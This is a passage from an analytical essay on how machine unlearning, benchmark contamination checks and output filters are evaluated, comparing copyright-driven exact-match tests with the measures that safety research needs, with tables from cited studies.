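More recent evaluations show that a model can pass a test of forgetting while retaining the information. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, applied a removal method to models that had learned facts about invented authors. A model could pass the standard test even though questions in another form could still extract the same facts. They had developed the method themselves, and it was the only one of the seven they compared that passed the standard test, so they were not examining a weak method. But they studied only this method in depth, and models may store real personal data differently from a few invented facts added late in training.

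*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that unlearning methods that look successful in tests of a model's output can leave substantial information in its internal representations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. This does not show that an ordinary user could extract the information.

The number of attempts matters as well, as it does for probabilistic extraction. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, argue that almost all existing methods fail because the removed information returns when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Their results for a small Llama model include an important control, a model that never trained on the facts. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one answer contained the correct fact, according to an automatic check:

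| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before removal | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| After removal with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| After removal with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| After removal with RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The 74.5% score for NPO, a widely used method, overstates how much information survived, because a control model that had never seen the facts scored 62.2%, presumably through lucky guesses and lenient marking. Only the difference of about 12 points suggests that information survived. BLUR-NPO scored below the control, so this test provides no evidence of a leak for that method.

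With RULE, a method that Reisizadeh and colleagues developed themselves, the model gives the correct answers only 4.1% of the time. A model that did not know the facts would produce them by chance far more often. RULE has therefore probably taught the model to avoid the correct answers. Such suppression may be enough for a chatbot, but the low score is not evidence that the weights no longer hold the facts.

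Copyright has directly influenced at least one removal method. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) cites recent agreements between AI companies and content creators as the reason for its method, which stops a model from reproducing a text but keeps its knowledge of the content. Russinovich and Salem trained models to memorize ten articles and then applied the method, which cut the longest match between output and article from more than 360 words to four or five. A model treated this way should still be able to answer questions about Harry Potter.

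This is a sensible goal for a novel but would be the wrong one for a paper about a dangerous pathogen, because the overlap would fall to almost nothing while the knowledge remained in the model. Russinovich and Salem do not suggest using their method for that purpose. It would become a safety problem only if a developer used the copyright measure to show that a model had lost a dangerous capability.

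### Leaked test questions

Developers use test scores to judge how capable a model is and what safeguards it needs. If the test questions were in the training data, the score may be too high. This could make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, or safer than it is on a test of safe behaviour.

Developers usually look for leaked test questions by searching the training data for matching text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a typical check, which cuts each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counts how many of them occur in the data. A question is "clean" if fewer than 20% do and "dirty" if at least 80% do. The K2-Horizon developers look for runs of eight matching tokens and then measure how far each match extends. *K2-Horizon* (2026) states that with this method, a test question "that was paraphrased or translated will not be found".

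Suppose one question asks how many sheep a farmer has left after selling 5 of 12, and another asks how many boats remain in a harbour when five of a dozen sail away. Both require the same subtraction, but an overlap check would treat them as unrelated.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such equivalents in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. A program first picked the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model then judged whether learning to solve each example would be enough to solve the question. They found at least one equivalent for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

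They then applied the overlap checks that AI developers have published and counted how many of these equivalents each check would have removed:

| Check | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3: run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4: run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

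The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds, because some of what Spiesberger and colleagues count as contamination is hard to distinguish from learning to program. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do all the time, so any large collection of code will contain solutions.

Their experiment on scores is more informative. They took MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, wrote four equivalents for each question in one half of the test, and mixed these 500 examples into a training set of 10,000. They trained three models on this mixture and, for comparison, on clean data. The models trained on the mixture scored 10–11 points higher on the other half of the test, for which they had seen no equivalents. Training on rephrased questions thus raised scores on questions that no overlap check could have linked to the training data.

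The size of the effect is uncertain. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's score fell during training. The researchers chose the number of equivalents to match the rate they estimated for MBPP, and found no natural equivalents of MuSR questions in Olmo's data. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rephrased questions barely helped, and one version lowered the score by more than eight points. Rephrased MBPP exercises also raised the score on a different programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like real learning than an inflated score. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against using their results to dismiss the abilities of language models.

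Exact matching is still useful. The same search found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test word for word in one of Olmo's training sets, an error the developers have since corrected.

Overlap checks miss rephrased questions, but lawsuits probably don't explain their popularity. The check for GPT-3 dates from 2020, before the first prominent suit over a generative model, and searching for strings takes much less computation than comparing meanings. Some developers do both. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which covers a cybersecurity model, describes a search for exact and partial matches followed by a search for training examples with a similar meaning.

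### When the product passes and the model does not

A company can reduce measured regurgitation to zero by adding a filter, without changing the model's weights. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted this as sufficient because no infringing text had reached users.

Whether a filter is good enough for safety depends on who runs the model. A company that keeps the model on its servers can maintain the filter, improve it and block users who misuse the product. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, and nobody can recall the copies. A test of the company's chatbot would then measure almost none of the risk from the published model.

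Further training can widen the gap even if nobody intends harm. Companies often train a model further on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that when they did this with unrelated text, safeguards added after the main training quickly stopped working, while the scores of models with filtered training data did not change. Two products could therefore test equally well when sold and differ greatly after a customer has adapted them.

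A product can also supply dangerous knowledge that its model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers to questions about dangerous biology, and the models used them well. A developer could show that the weights lack certain knowledge and then sell a product with a search tool that supplies it. (The researchers point out that the added danger may be small, because a person could use the same search tool without the model.) A safety test of the model alone would miss this, and a test of the product alone isn't enough either, because the product's filter can hide what the model knows.

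Legal rules that cover only outputs, such as the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice, give developers no reason to close this gap. If a provider complies by using a filter and later releases the weights, its record of clean outputs is no evidence of what others can extract from those weights.

### Why the distortion may be small

Safety researchers mostly use other measures, which is the best reason to doubt that legal preferences distort their work. They test for dangerous knowledge with questions, predictions and written answers, and no court ruling affects which of these they choose. Research on unlearning is less independent of the law, because the right to erasure helped define its goal and copyright inspired at least one of its methods. Even there, evaluations over the past two years have moved away from a single exact match and towards more forms of question, more attempts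 and tests of the model's internals.

Defenders of strict tests can also point out that lenient ones raise false alarms. On WMDP-Bio, someone who knows no biology can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. In the unlearning experiment, a model that had never seen the facts appeared to leak 62.2% of them. A developer that treated such figures as evidence of knowledge might delay a harmless model or abandon a removal method that works.

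These false alarms do call for controls, but exact matching is only one way to avoid them. O'Brien and colleagues discarded guessable questions, and Reisizadeh and colleagues included a model that could not have learned the answers. Both kept measures that ignore wording. The two fields may also differ in which errors they tolerate. Extraction researchers would rather miss some memorized text than raise a false alarm, which is reasonable when the result may support a lawsuit. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights of a model with knowledge of biological weapons may well prefer a false alarm to a miss, because a false alarm wastes time and money while a release is irreversible.

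The argument that litigation has funded better methods is harder to judge. Copyright disputes gave Cooper's team a motive for its study of books and, in part, for the matched comparison, but that does not show that litigation funded the work.

Safety researchers could use the results. A study of unlearning that reports how often a model reveals a removed fact must also estimate how often a model that never learned the fact would guess it, and the matched comparison provides a way to set the threshold. But the controls in *Deep Ignorance* and *Leak@k* come from standard practice in their own fields, and both teams saw the need for them without a copyright case.
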